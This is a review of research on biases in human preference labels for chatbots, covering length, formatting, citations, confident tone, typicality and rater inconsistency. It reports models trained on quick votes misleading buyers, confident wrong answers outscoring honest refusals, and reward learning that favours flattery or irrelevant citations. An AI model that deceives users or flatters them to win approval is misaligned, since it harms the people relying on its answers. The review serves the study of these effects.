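Respecting users' preferences is harder when users disagree. Suppose 60% of users always prefer an answer with bullet points and 40% never do. Their pooled labels give bullet points a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, the same lead as if every user chose them 60% of the time. If the model initially uses bullet points half the time, training at an optimization pressure of β = 10 (a weight of 0.1 on the distance penalty) would multiply that lead by ten. The model would then use bullet points about 98% of the time, including for the 40% of users who dislike them.

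Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (*Personalized Benchmarking*, 2026) looked for such differences among 115 Chatbot Arena users who had each cast at least 25 votes. They ranked the models separately for each user and compared each ranking with the pooled one, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation averaged 0.04 and was below 0.1 for 57% of users, which, taken at face value, means the pooled ranking reflects the preferences of hardly any of them.

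However, much of the gap could be noise. The users averaged 59 prompts each, and there were 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. A model that a user would choose 60% of the time still has an 18% chance of losing at least four of six comparisons. Gârbacea and colleagues did not test how low the correlation would fall if all users had the same preferences and their votes differed only by chance. The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 under Elo, a chess rating system that updates scores after every game, so the choice of formula mattered a great deal. The researchers also found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict that user's ranking of the models, but they checked this on just 18 users, whom they had also used to choose the prediction model.

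PRISM gives clearer evidence about length. Chen and colleagues estimate that the weight people put on it averages 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, only about 9% of people would prefer shorter answers, other things being equal. The pooled preference for length therefore matches the direction of most people's preferences, but not their strength.

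Serving each person's own taste is harder. Participants had about six conversations each, too few to estimate an individual's weights reliably. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of answer pairs as the participant's scores did, and the most useful personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that training on each person's own ratings barely beat training on everyone's. Participants chose the personalized model's first answer in 31.8% of trials and the pooled model's in 28.5%.

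### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Some labels may not record anyone's preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, start from sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. People also form "constructed preferences" on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so describing the same odds as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

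The researchers searched PRISM for cases in which one person had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. They found 683 such pairs, and in 136 of them the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Of 44 inconsistent cases with identical text, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

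By the same measure, four-fifths of the repeated pairs were consistent. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers picked them for their inconsistency. A score out of 100 is probably harder to repeat than a choice between two answers. But choices can be unclear too. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports repeatedly finding pairs on which even trained raters could not confidently say which answer was better, and describes some preferences as "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

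If raters with no opinion answer at random, their answers mostly cancel out, like any individual error. Preferences that raters construct when asked may not cancel out, because raters without a settled view may all fall back on the same salient feature, such as a neat layout. The labels would then look as if the raters had a considered preference for neat layouts.

In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a request is, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. But consistent raters are not necessarily right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

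A preference can also be real even if it is new. Few people know in advance how they want a chatbot to lay out tax advice, and they may find out by seeing two versions. A better reason to doubt a preference is that the same person chooses differently when shown the same pair again. Most datasets can't be used to check for this because annotators rarely see the same pair twice.

### Standards that rise over time

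People may also judge the same answers more harshly as they get used to better ones. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Voters could pick a winner, declare a tie or say that both answers were bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs often compared in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

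The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Measured changes in the prompts and the site's interface did not explain the rise in harshness. The data can't show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting flaws.

Choices between the two answers were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. This is reassuring for pairwise labels, but less so for thumbs-up ratings or fixed quality thresholds, because an answer that was acceptable in 2023 might not have been a year later. Voters' taste for length or layout could still have changed, since the result covers which model won but not why. Chen and colleagues also caution against removing all such drift, because users' needs may really have risen.

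### Three targets for a preference label

Whether a preference for presentation counts as a bias depends on what the labels are supposed to capture. There are three possible targets:

- what raters choose at once
- what they would choose after checking
- what is true or useful, whatever anyone chooses

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured something close to all three in an experiment with 200 people. Participants used a chatbot to help them shop for a product that had to meet a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot right after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether their product met the requirement. The researchers also scored how useful each decision was. A product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the lowest.

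One chatbot learned from immediate feedback and the other from feedback given after a simulated outcome. During training, a language model gave this feedback in place of human raters.

| Chatbot's training feedback | Rating at once (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Usefulness (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 |

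One chatbot was much worse than the other, but the difference barely showed in immediate ratings. In an example from the training experiments, a model trained on immediate feedback told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Participants who bought on such advice were unhappy once they found out. Of the worse chatbot's users, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the other's.

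Outside an experiment, nobody tells users the outcome, and they vary in how often they check answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 82 participants consulted outside sources on all six questions and 63 on none. The survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people do not check chatbots' answers consistently. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) caught fewer wrong answers when they checked against supporting information written by a language model than when they checked against the source document.

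Code is easier to check, because a rater can run it. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena that runs the code for voters. It gives the example of two photo gallery programs whose code looks reasonable, though only one produces a working gallery. The paper does not compare people's votes before and after running the code, so the example doesn't show how often votes would change.

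A developer who trains on quick votes to avoid overruling users is still choosing for them, because this treats their first impressions as what they want. Whether a preference for a certain tone, length or famous name is a bias can depend on what the labels are meant to measure.

Suppose a user shares an essay and correctly says that its argument holds up. Two chatbots give identical comments, but one opens with warm praise. Raters may prefer the answer with praise both at first and after checking the comments, so this preference is not a bias if the labels are meant to record either choice. It is a bias if the labels are meant to record accuracy, because the answers are equally accurate. In human preference labels, when users made valid claims about their own actions or work, the more validating answer won more often than it lost, by 15.1 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 11.5 in Chatbot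 Arena. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that even when raters reward validation for the right reason, their labels can teach a model to associate agreement with reward, which could lead it to praise a bad essay too.

Whether a preference for longer answers is a bias depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose raters compare two answers about a broken internet connection. The short one says to restart the router, which works for nine users in ten, and the long one adds the fix that the tenth user needs. Raters choosing at once may favor the long answer because it looks complete, but most would probably prefer the short one after trying the advice. The preference for length is a bias if the standard is what raters choose after trying the advice, but not if it is usefulness to everyone who asks, because only the long answer gets all ten users back online.

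Fame can mislead raters on a question of fact. Suppose a user asks who first explained nuclear fission, and one answer names Albert Einstein while another correctly names Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch. Raters who vote quickly may choose Einstein. A label recording that vote is accurate about their immediate choice, but biased as a record of what is true or of what they would choose after looking up the answer. If the user had asked for a physicist whom schoolchildren would recognize, a label favoring Einstein would be accurate for all three targets.

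## How far length, formatting, citations and confident wording sway raters

Arenas publish many of their votes along with the answers, so researchers can check what winning answers have in common. Winners tend to be longer and more heavily formatted than losers. But models that often win also tend to format heavily, so a simple count can't show whether voters like the formatting or the models that use it. Researchers usually separate these two effects with style control.

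### What style control measures

Style control adds differences in surface features to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Bigl(s_A - s_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Bigr).$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' scores and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. For each feature $f$, such as bold text, $\Delta_f$ is how much more of it A's answer has than B's, and $\gamma_f$ is the weight that voters appear to give it. Analysts usually measure $\Delta_f$ in standard deviations, so one unit is a typical difference between two answers. A regression finds the scores and weights that best fit the votes. The adjusted ranking uses only the scores, which estimate how the models would do if their answers had equal amounts of every feature.

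If two models have equal scores and the weight on bold text is 0.17, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer wins about 54% of the time. Its odds of winning are $e^{0.17} \approx 1.19$ to 1, which is 19% better than even. Researchers often report weights as this percentage increase in odds.

The regression can separate voters' response to bold text from their opinion of a model because each model's use of bold varies from answer to answer. If a model wins more often when its answers have more bold text than usual, the weight on bold text is positive. The effect of anything that stays the same across a model's answers is included in that model's score.

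The weight does not show why voters chose as they did. Suppose one standard deviation of extra bold text adds $b$ to the log-odds by itself, and answers with more bold text are also better by $c$ on average, perhaps because models use it when they have several distinct points to make. The regression has no measure of quality, so its weight is roughly $b + c$. A weight of 0.17 could be all bias, with $c = 0$, or 0.05 bias and 0.12 quality. The adjusted ranking removes the full 0.17 in both cases, and in the second, most of that is quality.

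A feature's weight also depends on which other features the analyst includes. Long answers usually contain more bold text, so an analyst who leaves out length will attribute part of its effect to bold text.

### The first adjusted rankings

The method came to arenas from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge tended to favor longer answers, so in 2024 Dubois and colleagues released a length-controlled version, which uses a regression to estimate how often the judge would prefer a model if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

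Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, applied the same idea to human votes that August. They controlled for length and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two answers by their total, because 20 extra tokens (word pieces) matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33 on this scale, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by 0.02.

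Length had a much larger weight than any of the formatting features. The adjustment moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The new order seemed more believable to the many users who had wondered why Claude ranked so low. But Li and colleagues warned that length and quality may go together. For example, a model that works through a problem step by step writes more and is more likely to get it right. They planned randomized trials to measure how much of the effect came from style itself.

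In 2025, Arena added emoji and tone to the features it adjusts for. A language model sorted answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered Grok 3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for expressive answers, and raised Claude 3.7, whose answers are more restrained.

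Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, winning 54% of their head-to-head comparisons. Arena attributes this to some users asking for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me", and being disappointed by a polite refusal. A cheerful tone may likewise win partly because it suits the prompts on which models use it, and a regression that includes only tone can't distinguish this from a general preference for cheerfulness.

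### What wins a vote in the French arena

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the most detailed analysis of arena votes so far. It covers 137,293 French-language votes, excluding ties, from compar:IA, the French government's arena, and ranks 116 models. Because about 11% of the conversations continued after the vote, the analysis measures each answer as it stood when the user voted.

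The table gives the change in the odds of winning for one standard deviation more of each feature, with the models' identities held fixed.

| Feature | Tested alone | With other formatting held fixed | With length and language held fixed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
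| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The last column uses the 127,092 votes with every measurement available. On those votes, controlling for length and language cut the figure for bold text nearly in half, from 20.4%, and removed almost all of the apparent effect of lists. Lists, headings, bold text and length usually occur together, and the votes contain too few answers with one but not the others to show how much each contributes.

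Vocabulary variety, the share of different words in a moving window of 50 words, had the most stable effect apart from bold text and was almost unrelated to length. Unlike formatting, it can be noticed only by reading the answer. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling it richness of language, because an answer full of specific terms also scores high. If those terms explain the effect, these voters were rewarding substance.

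Other results also suggest that voters respond partly to usefulness. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 44.6% for answers shorter than the median and by 6.3% for longer ones. Extra text is more likely to fill a gap in a short answer. Code blocks helped on coding prompts (+13.1%) and hurt on writing prompts (−6.1%). Bold text helped most in advice and summaries, and showed no clear effect in translations, where there is little reason to emphasize anything. The researchers sorted prompts into tasks by keyword, so the comparisons between tasks are rough.

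Bold text mattered much less in longer conversations. With only formatting controlled, it raised a response's odds of winning by 30.1% when the user voted after one exchange and by 7.4% when the user voted after several. With every feature controlled, the figures were 15.8% and 3.1%. The effect of vocabulary variety hardly changed. Perhaps voters rely on visible structure when they know little else about two models, and pay less attention to it once they have seen how each handles a follow-up. But users decide whether to continue, so short and long conversations may also differ in their prompts or in how good the first answers were.

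Visible structure can also help readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues improved learning on average. Those studies used teaching materials, so the results may not carry over to chatbot answers, but they make it less likely that raters' preference for bold text is entirely a mistake.

compar:IA's visitors are not a random sample of the French public. Termignon and colleagues report that schools and universities use the site widely. Without user accounts, nobody can tell whether a small number of people cast many of the votes.

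### Does the adjustment bring rankings closer to capability?

Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The arena's live leaderboard uses different data. In July 2026, turning on style control there moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

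The adjusted ranking seems right because few experts would expect 46 models to be better than GPT-5.3. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes. If style control removed bias and kept capability, the adjusted rankings should have agreed better with the benchmarks.

The adjusted rankings did not agree with benchmark results better than the raw arena ranking did. The broadest comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the arena was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. All these differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the comparison doesn't show that the raw ranking is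 better. The comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the models whose positions changed most on the live site.

A likely reason for the result is that capable models also format more. A model's average use of bold text, headings and lists correlated at 0.60 with its raw rating. Because the ratings come from the same votes, the correlation could mean that formatting wins votes or that good models use more formatting. In the second case, subtracting the effect of formatting removes some of the evidence that a model is good. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

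### Citations that don't support the claim

Voters can check a citation, unlike bold text. A link makes an answer more useful only if the page backs up the claim, and voters can't tell whether it does without opening it.

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that could search the web. Its 11,650 users came from 136 countries. Length and number of citations both had positive weights, 0.334 and 0.209. If two answers were otherwise evenly matched, making one of them one standard deviation longer would raise its chance of winning to 58%, and giving it one standard deviation more citations would raise it to 55%. On simple factual questions, the weight on length was less than half as large.

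The researchers then used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims and compare each claim with the page it cited. Citations that supported the claim had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant citations, which neither supported nor contradicted it, had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Voters seem to have rewarded citations with little regard for what was on the cited page.

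Miroyan and colleagues stress that this is only a correlation. An answer that makes many points will usually have more citations of every kind, including irrelevant ones, so voters may have been rewarding the number of points. Many of the irrelevant pages were also on a related topic, which a user could still find helpful. But if voters had regularly opened the links, answers whose citations supported their claims would probably have had a clear advantage.

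Answers that cited Wikipedia, the best-known source, did slightly worse with voters than others with the same number of citations (−0.07). Those that cited technical sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's articles are often too broad for the question, or too old for questions about the news.

### Researchers as raters

Scientists who vote on answers about their own field should be harder to impress. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an arena for questions about scientific literature. Most of its early data came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed papers and an hour of training. When they judged the same pair again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time, so most of their labels reflected a stable preference.

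| Feature | Weight in Search Arena | Weight in SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |

The researchers gave length less than half the weight that Search Arena's users did, and they gave the number of citations hardly any weight. Most importantly, they penalized citations that did not support the claim.

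Expertise is the obvious explanation, but the two arenas also differ in other ways. In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved papers, and the organizers removed bold text, bullet points and other formatting. This may have made the answers more alike. If so, a standard deviation represented a smaller difference between answers, and the weight would be smaller even with the same voters. Zhao and colleagues also counted irrelevant and contradicting citations together, so a strong dislike of contradicting citations could produce the negative weight even if researchers were indifferent to irrelevant ones.

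In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of SciArena's votes with more controls. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, measured as the entropy of the sources. An answer with eight citations has a diversity of 3 bits if each is to a different paper and zero if all are to the same one. They also estimated how much of each answer's content was missing from the competing answer.

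With these held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while the same increase in diversity raised it by 1.8. Unique content raised it by 4.2 points. Length no longer had a clear effect. The original analysis may therefore have given length and citation count positive weights because longer answers contained more information and drew on more papers. Researchers seem to have disliked repeated citations of the same paper.

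The same analysis of a second dataset, ResearchQA, gave similar results for citations but not for length. Its 31 annotators, all with doctoral training, favored diverse citations (+11.7 points) but disliked higher citation counts (−6.5) and citations that didn't match the reference list (−10.1). Answers one standard deviation longer were 21.4 points more likely to win. However, the dataset has only 169 usable comparisons, all between the same two models, and the analysis did not control for which model wrote which answer, so if the better model also wrote more, its quality would show up as an effect of length.

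LLM judges did not reproduce the researchers' preferences. Hou and colleagues tested four open models on the same answers, and three favored longer ones in both datasets. All four rewarded diverse citations in SciArena more strongly than people did. An increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the LLM judges, compared with 1.8 with people. The judges could not open the cited papers. When Hou and colleagues replaced the years in an answer's reference list with random wrong ones, all four judges became less likely to choose it, and they penalized these years more than impossible future ones. The judges evidently responded to how the references looked, but it is unclear how much they were assessing whether the references were real.

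### Answers with deliberate mistakes

Researchers who write the answers themselves know which one is better, so they have to guess less than they would with arena votes. For *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them by hand. Some versions were correct, and others had factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each kind came in lengths of about 100 and 50 words. A crowd of 377 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers made 5,280 comparisons. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, made 200.

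The table gives Elo ratings for five of the versions. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one.

| Version | Crowd | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The crowd rated the long answers with major errors above the short correct ones. The 55-point gap means a wrong answer would get about 58% of the crowd's votes, counting a tie as half a vote, compared with about 31% among the experts. The errors were obvious. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of yoga and flute-playing.

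Some workers may hardly have read the answers, although the site made them wait 20 seconds before voting. Careless voting pulls all ratings toward 1000, which helps explain why the crowd's ratings lie so close together. But random votes would not put the long wrong answer ahead of the short right one, so even workers who only glanced at the answers must have tended to pick the longer one. Even when asked to judge accuracy separately from helpfulness and language, workers rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short correct ones.

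The experts were much better than the crowd at noticing errors, but they favored longer answers at least as strongly. Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 lowered its score by 133 points with the experts and 121 with the crowd. A shorter answer also contains less advice, so the experiment shows that people prefer a fuller answer, but not that they would prefer the same advice padded out to twice the length.

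This is an early result. The raters judged answers from a 2023 model, and experts made only about 30 comparisons for each version. The experts qualified through their education rather than knowledge of the topics, so their advantage over the crowd may come from more careful reading.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone keeps raters from noticing errors. They gave five language models hidden instructions to answer assertively, cautiously, in simple words or in complex ones, and collected 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another marked errors. The researchers then checked 300 of the answers themselves.

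The table shows the percentage of answers marked as containing a factual error, leaving out those in which the model refused to help.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The assertive answers contained errors about twice as often as the cautious ones, but crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. Crowdworkers missed many errors in every style. They marked errors a little over half as often as the researchers did in cautious answers, and about a tenth as often in assertive ones. Complex language had no comparable effect.

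The researchers based their figures on about 60 answers per style and do not claim to be an unbiased standard. The instructions also changed what the answers said, so the experiment compares answers to the same prompt that differ in content as well as tone. Cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, and 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% without any instruction.

Even so, raters probably found fewer errors in the answers that had more because a confident tone made them less suspicious. Differences in content can't easily explain this. Another part of the study suggests how an overall impression can affect judgments of fact. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters answers to a different prompt, raters marked them as factually wrong more often, even though being off topic doesn't make an answer false.

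Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68). Raters may have liked assertive answers, or they may have perceived good answers as assertive. Factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals did. Rewards based on such ratings could therefore be higher for a confident wrong answer than for an honest refusal.

### Newer tests of hedging

Later experiments have mostly tested whether people rely on confident answers, not which answers they prefer. The main finding of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) is in its title. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) provides a cleaner test. Its 210 participants read messages from an AI partner about where it had placed puzzle pieces. In most conditions they could not see the board, and the partner had placed only about 36% of the pieces correctly.

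| What participants saw | Average rating of correctness (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Generic message | 77.6 | 78.3% |
| More detailed message | 67.3 | 57.1% |
| Hedged message | 56.1 | 36.4% |
| The board itself | 53.7 | 30.1% |

Hedging made people nearly as skeptical as seeing the board did, and it also helped them tell right moves from wrong ones. In a smaller exploratory group of 42 people, the hedges depended on a threshold in the model's own uncertainty. These participants accepted 50.2% of wrong moves, and their judgments did not improve in the same way. Hedging seems useful to the extent that it appears in the right places.

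*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a model's hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people's own answers more accurate. The hedges also made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it. If raters treat their own confidence as a sign of quality, they may vote against a model whose hedges helped them get the right answer.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined datasets used for RLHF and found that raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. Because that finding comes from existing labels, it has the same weakness as the arena analyses. Knowledgeable writers have less reason to hedge, so raters who prefer correct answers would also choose fewer hedged ones.

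### Shared preferences and causal effects

The preference for longer answers appears nearly everywhere. Zhao and colleagues list weights on length of 0.14 in SciArena, 0.25 in Chatbot Arena, 0.27 in Vision Arena, where users ask about images, and 0.33 in Search Arena. compar:IA's 8.3% corresponds to about 0.08, though with many more features held fixed. Between evenly matched answers, these weights would give the longer one 52% to 58% of the votes. Workers on Mechanical Turk and people with master's degrees also preferred longer answers.

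Part of the preference for longer answers is a preference for content. Among the researchers who vote on SciArena, the effect of length disappeared once Hou and colleagues accounted for the content each answer added. No similar analysis exists for the general public, so ordinary voters may reward length for its own sake while specialists don't.

Formatting helps responses win votes in both Chatbot Arena and compar:IA, whose voters come mostly from the general public. Its effect on scientists is unknown because SciArena removed formatting. Raters differ most clearly on citations: the public rewarded irrelevant ones, while researchers penalized poor support and repetition. A developer who hires specialists can therefore expect better labels on sourcing, but has less reason to expect that length will stop mattering.

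Much less is known about which of these effects are causal. Wu and Aji's experiment shows that halving an answer makes people like it less, but halving also removes content. For lists, the best evidence is still the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which people usually chose the version with a list. That seems to conflict with compar:IA, where lists had almost no independent effect. But each rewritten pair set a list against plain prose, whereas in an arena both answers often contain lists, and one more bullet point may not matter.

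Confident wording clearly affects what people believe and which errors they notice. It probably affects their votes too, but none of these experiments compared preference labels for confident and hedged versions of the same claim. For citations, these studies provide only correlations and no experiments with human raters.

Bold text has the most consistent effect of the formatting features, and it could matter a good deal after training. If its 11% advantage is entirely causal and a reward model learns it exactly, training at an optimization pressure of β = 10 would shift the probabilities of two equally likely answers that differ only by one standard deviation of bold text to about 74% and 26%. If most of the 11% instead exists because answers with more bold text tend to be better, the same training would mainly improve quality.

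Zilinskas and colleagues propose testing the effect of bold text by having arenas show some visitors an answer with its bold text and others the same answer without it. They predict that if voters use bold text as a guide when they have little else to go on, removing it should change more votes after a single exchange than after several.

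## Whether labels favor famous names and familiar text

Raters may also respond to how familiar an answer seems. That could mean three different things:

- Raters prefer familiar wording.
- Raters prefer answers that mention famous people, brands or sources.
- Trained models favor famous names, whatever raters prefer.

Each of these needs separate evidence. A rater who likes conventional prose may not care about brands. A model may recommend Nike because the name appeared often in its training text, even if no rater preferred an answer that mentioned the company.

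Two ideas from psychology make a preference for the familiar plausible. In 1968 Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more. Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer later proposed the recognition heuristic, in which people who recognize only one of two options infer that it ranks higher on whatever they are judging. When asked which of two cities is larger, for example, they choose the one they have heard of. This often works, because large cities are in the news more. But the heuristic applies only when one option is unknown, so it can't predict a choice between two famous brands.

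### Do raters prefer familiar wording?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call a preference for conventional text typicality bias. They measure how typical an answer is by how probable a base model finds it, a base model being one that has only learned to predict text. Their formula for the reward is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x),$$

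plus a noise term that does not depend on the answer. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness. If $\alpha$ is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, an earlier Nvidia dataset in which people scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, the more typical answer usually had the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 42% to 47% better odds of being rated more helpful, which means it would be preferred in about 59% of otherwise even comparisons.

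Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability in 54% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence about people, because the researchers could not match these pairs on correctness and GPT-4 supplied all the labels in one dataset.

Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers may differ in clarity or completeness. Muddled text is improbable, and raters have good reason to dislike it. The regression also leaves out length. Raters tend to favor longer answers, and words late in a long answer are easier to predict because more text comes before them. Some of the 0.57 may therefore reflect a preference for better or longer answers.

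Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, had difficulty separating predictability from quality. They wanted pairs of short stories that were equally good but not equally predictable. Their methods included making the model choose its words more randomly and pairing ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability. Both researchers then read eight pairs without knowing which story was more predictable, and they preferred the more predictable one in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a map showing a river that, according to the next line, had not existed for centuries. Eight pairs and two readers are too few for a firm conclusion, but a rater who chose the more predictable story in such a pair would often have chosen the better one.

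### From typical wording to narrow output

Chatbots tend to give the same few answers again and again, which researchers call mode collapse. Asked repeatedly to name a US state, for example, a chatbot may keep returning to California and Texas. Zhang and colleagues argue that typicality bias in the labels is one cause. Putting their reward into the formula for the ideal trained policy gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha\beta}\; e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x,y)},$$

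where β is optimization pressure. (Zhang and colleagues use β for its inverse.) Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the exponent on the base model's probability matters. Any exponent above 1 makes the likeliest answers likelier still.

Suppose two equally funny jokes differ only in typicality, and the base model tells the first 60% of the time and the second 40%. With α = 0.57 and β = 10, the exponent is 6.7, so the trained model tells the first joke 94% of the time.

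But this calculation mixes two scales. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For jokes of 100 tokens, the measured 0.57 corresponds to 0.0057 in the formula. The exponent is then about 1.06, and the first joke's share rises only from 60% to 61%.

The measured bias could still push a model toward blander, more conventional writing, but by itself it would not make the model tell the same long joke every time. If the tokens in a conventional style of joke are on average 35% more probable than those in another style, the conventional style gets a reward about 0.17 higher. At β = 10, that multiplies its odds by 5.5. For single-token answers, such as the name of a state, the two scales are the same and the original calculation holds.

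The timing of the change also suggests labels are only part of the cause. Nik Khah and Bahreini had two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write stories at each stage of training. They measured how hard each story was for a base model from the other family to predict.

| Training stage | Change in surprise, OLMo-2 | Change in surprise, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | −9.2% | −24.9% |
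| After preference training | −7.0% | −24.0% |

Both figures are changes from the base model. The stories had become more predictable before the models were trained on any preference labels, and preference training did not add to the change. By another measure it did, since stories written after preference training were more familiar to each family's own final model than those written before it. The study used only ten story prompts.

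Narrowing is not inevitable either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should match. A narrowed model may also still be able to produce varied answers. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, creative writing was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when they asked for one answer.

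### Do LLM judges prefer predictable text?

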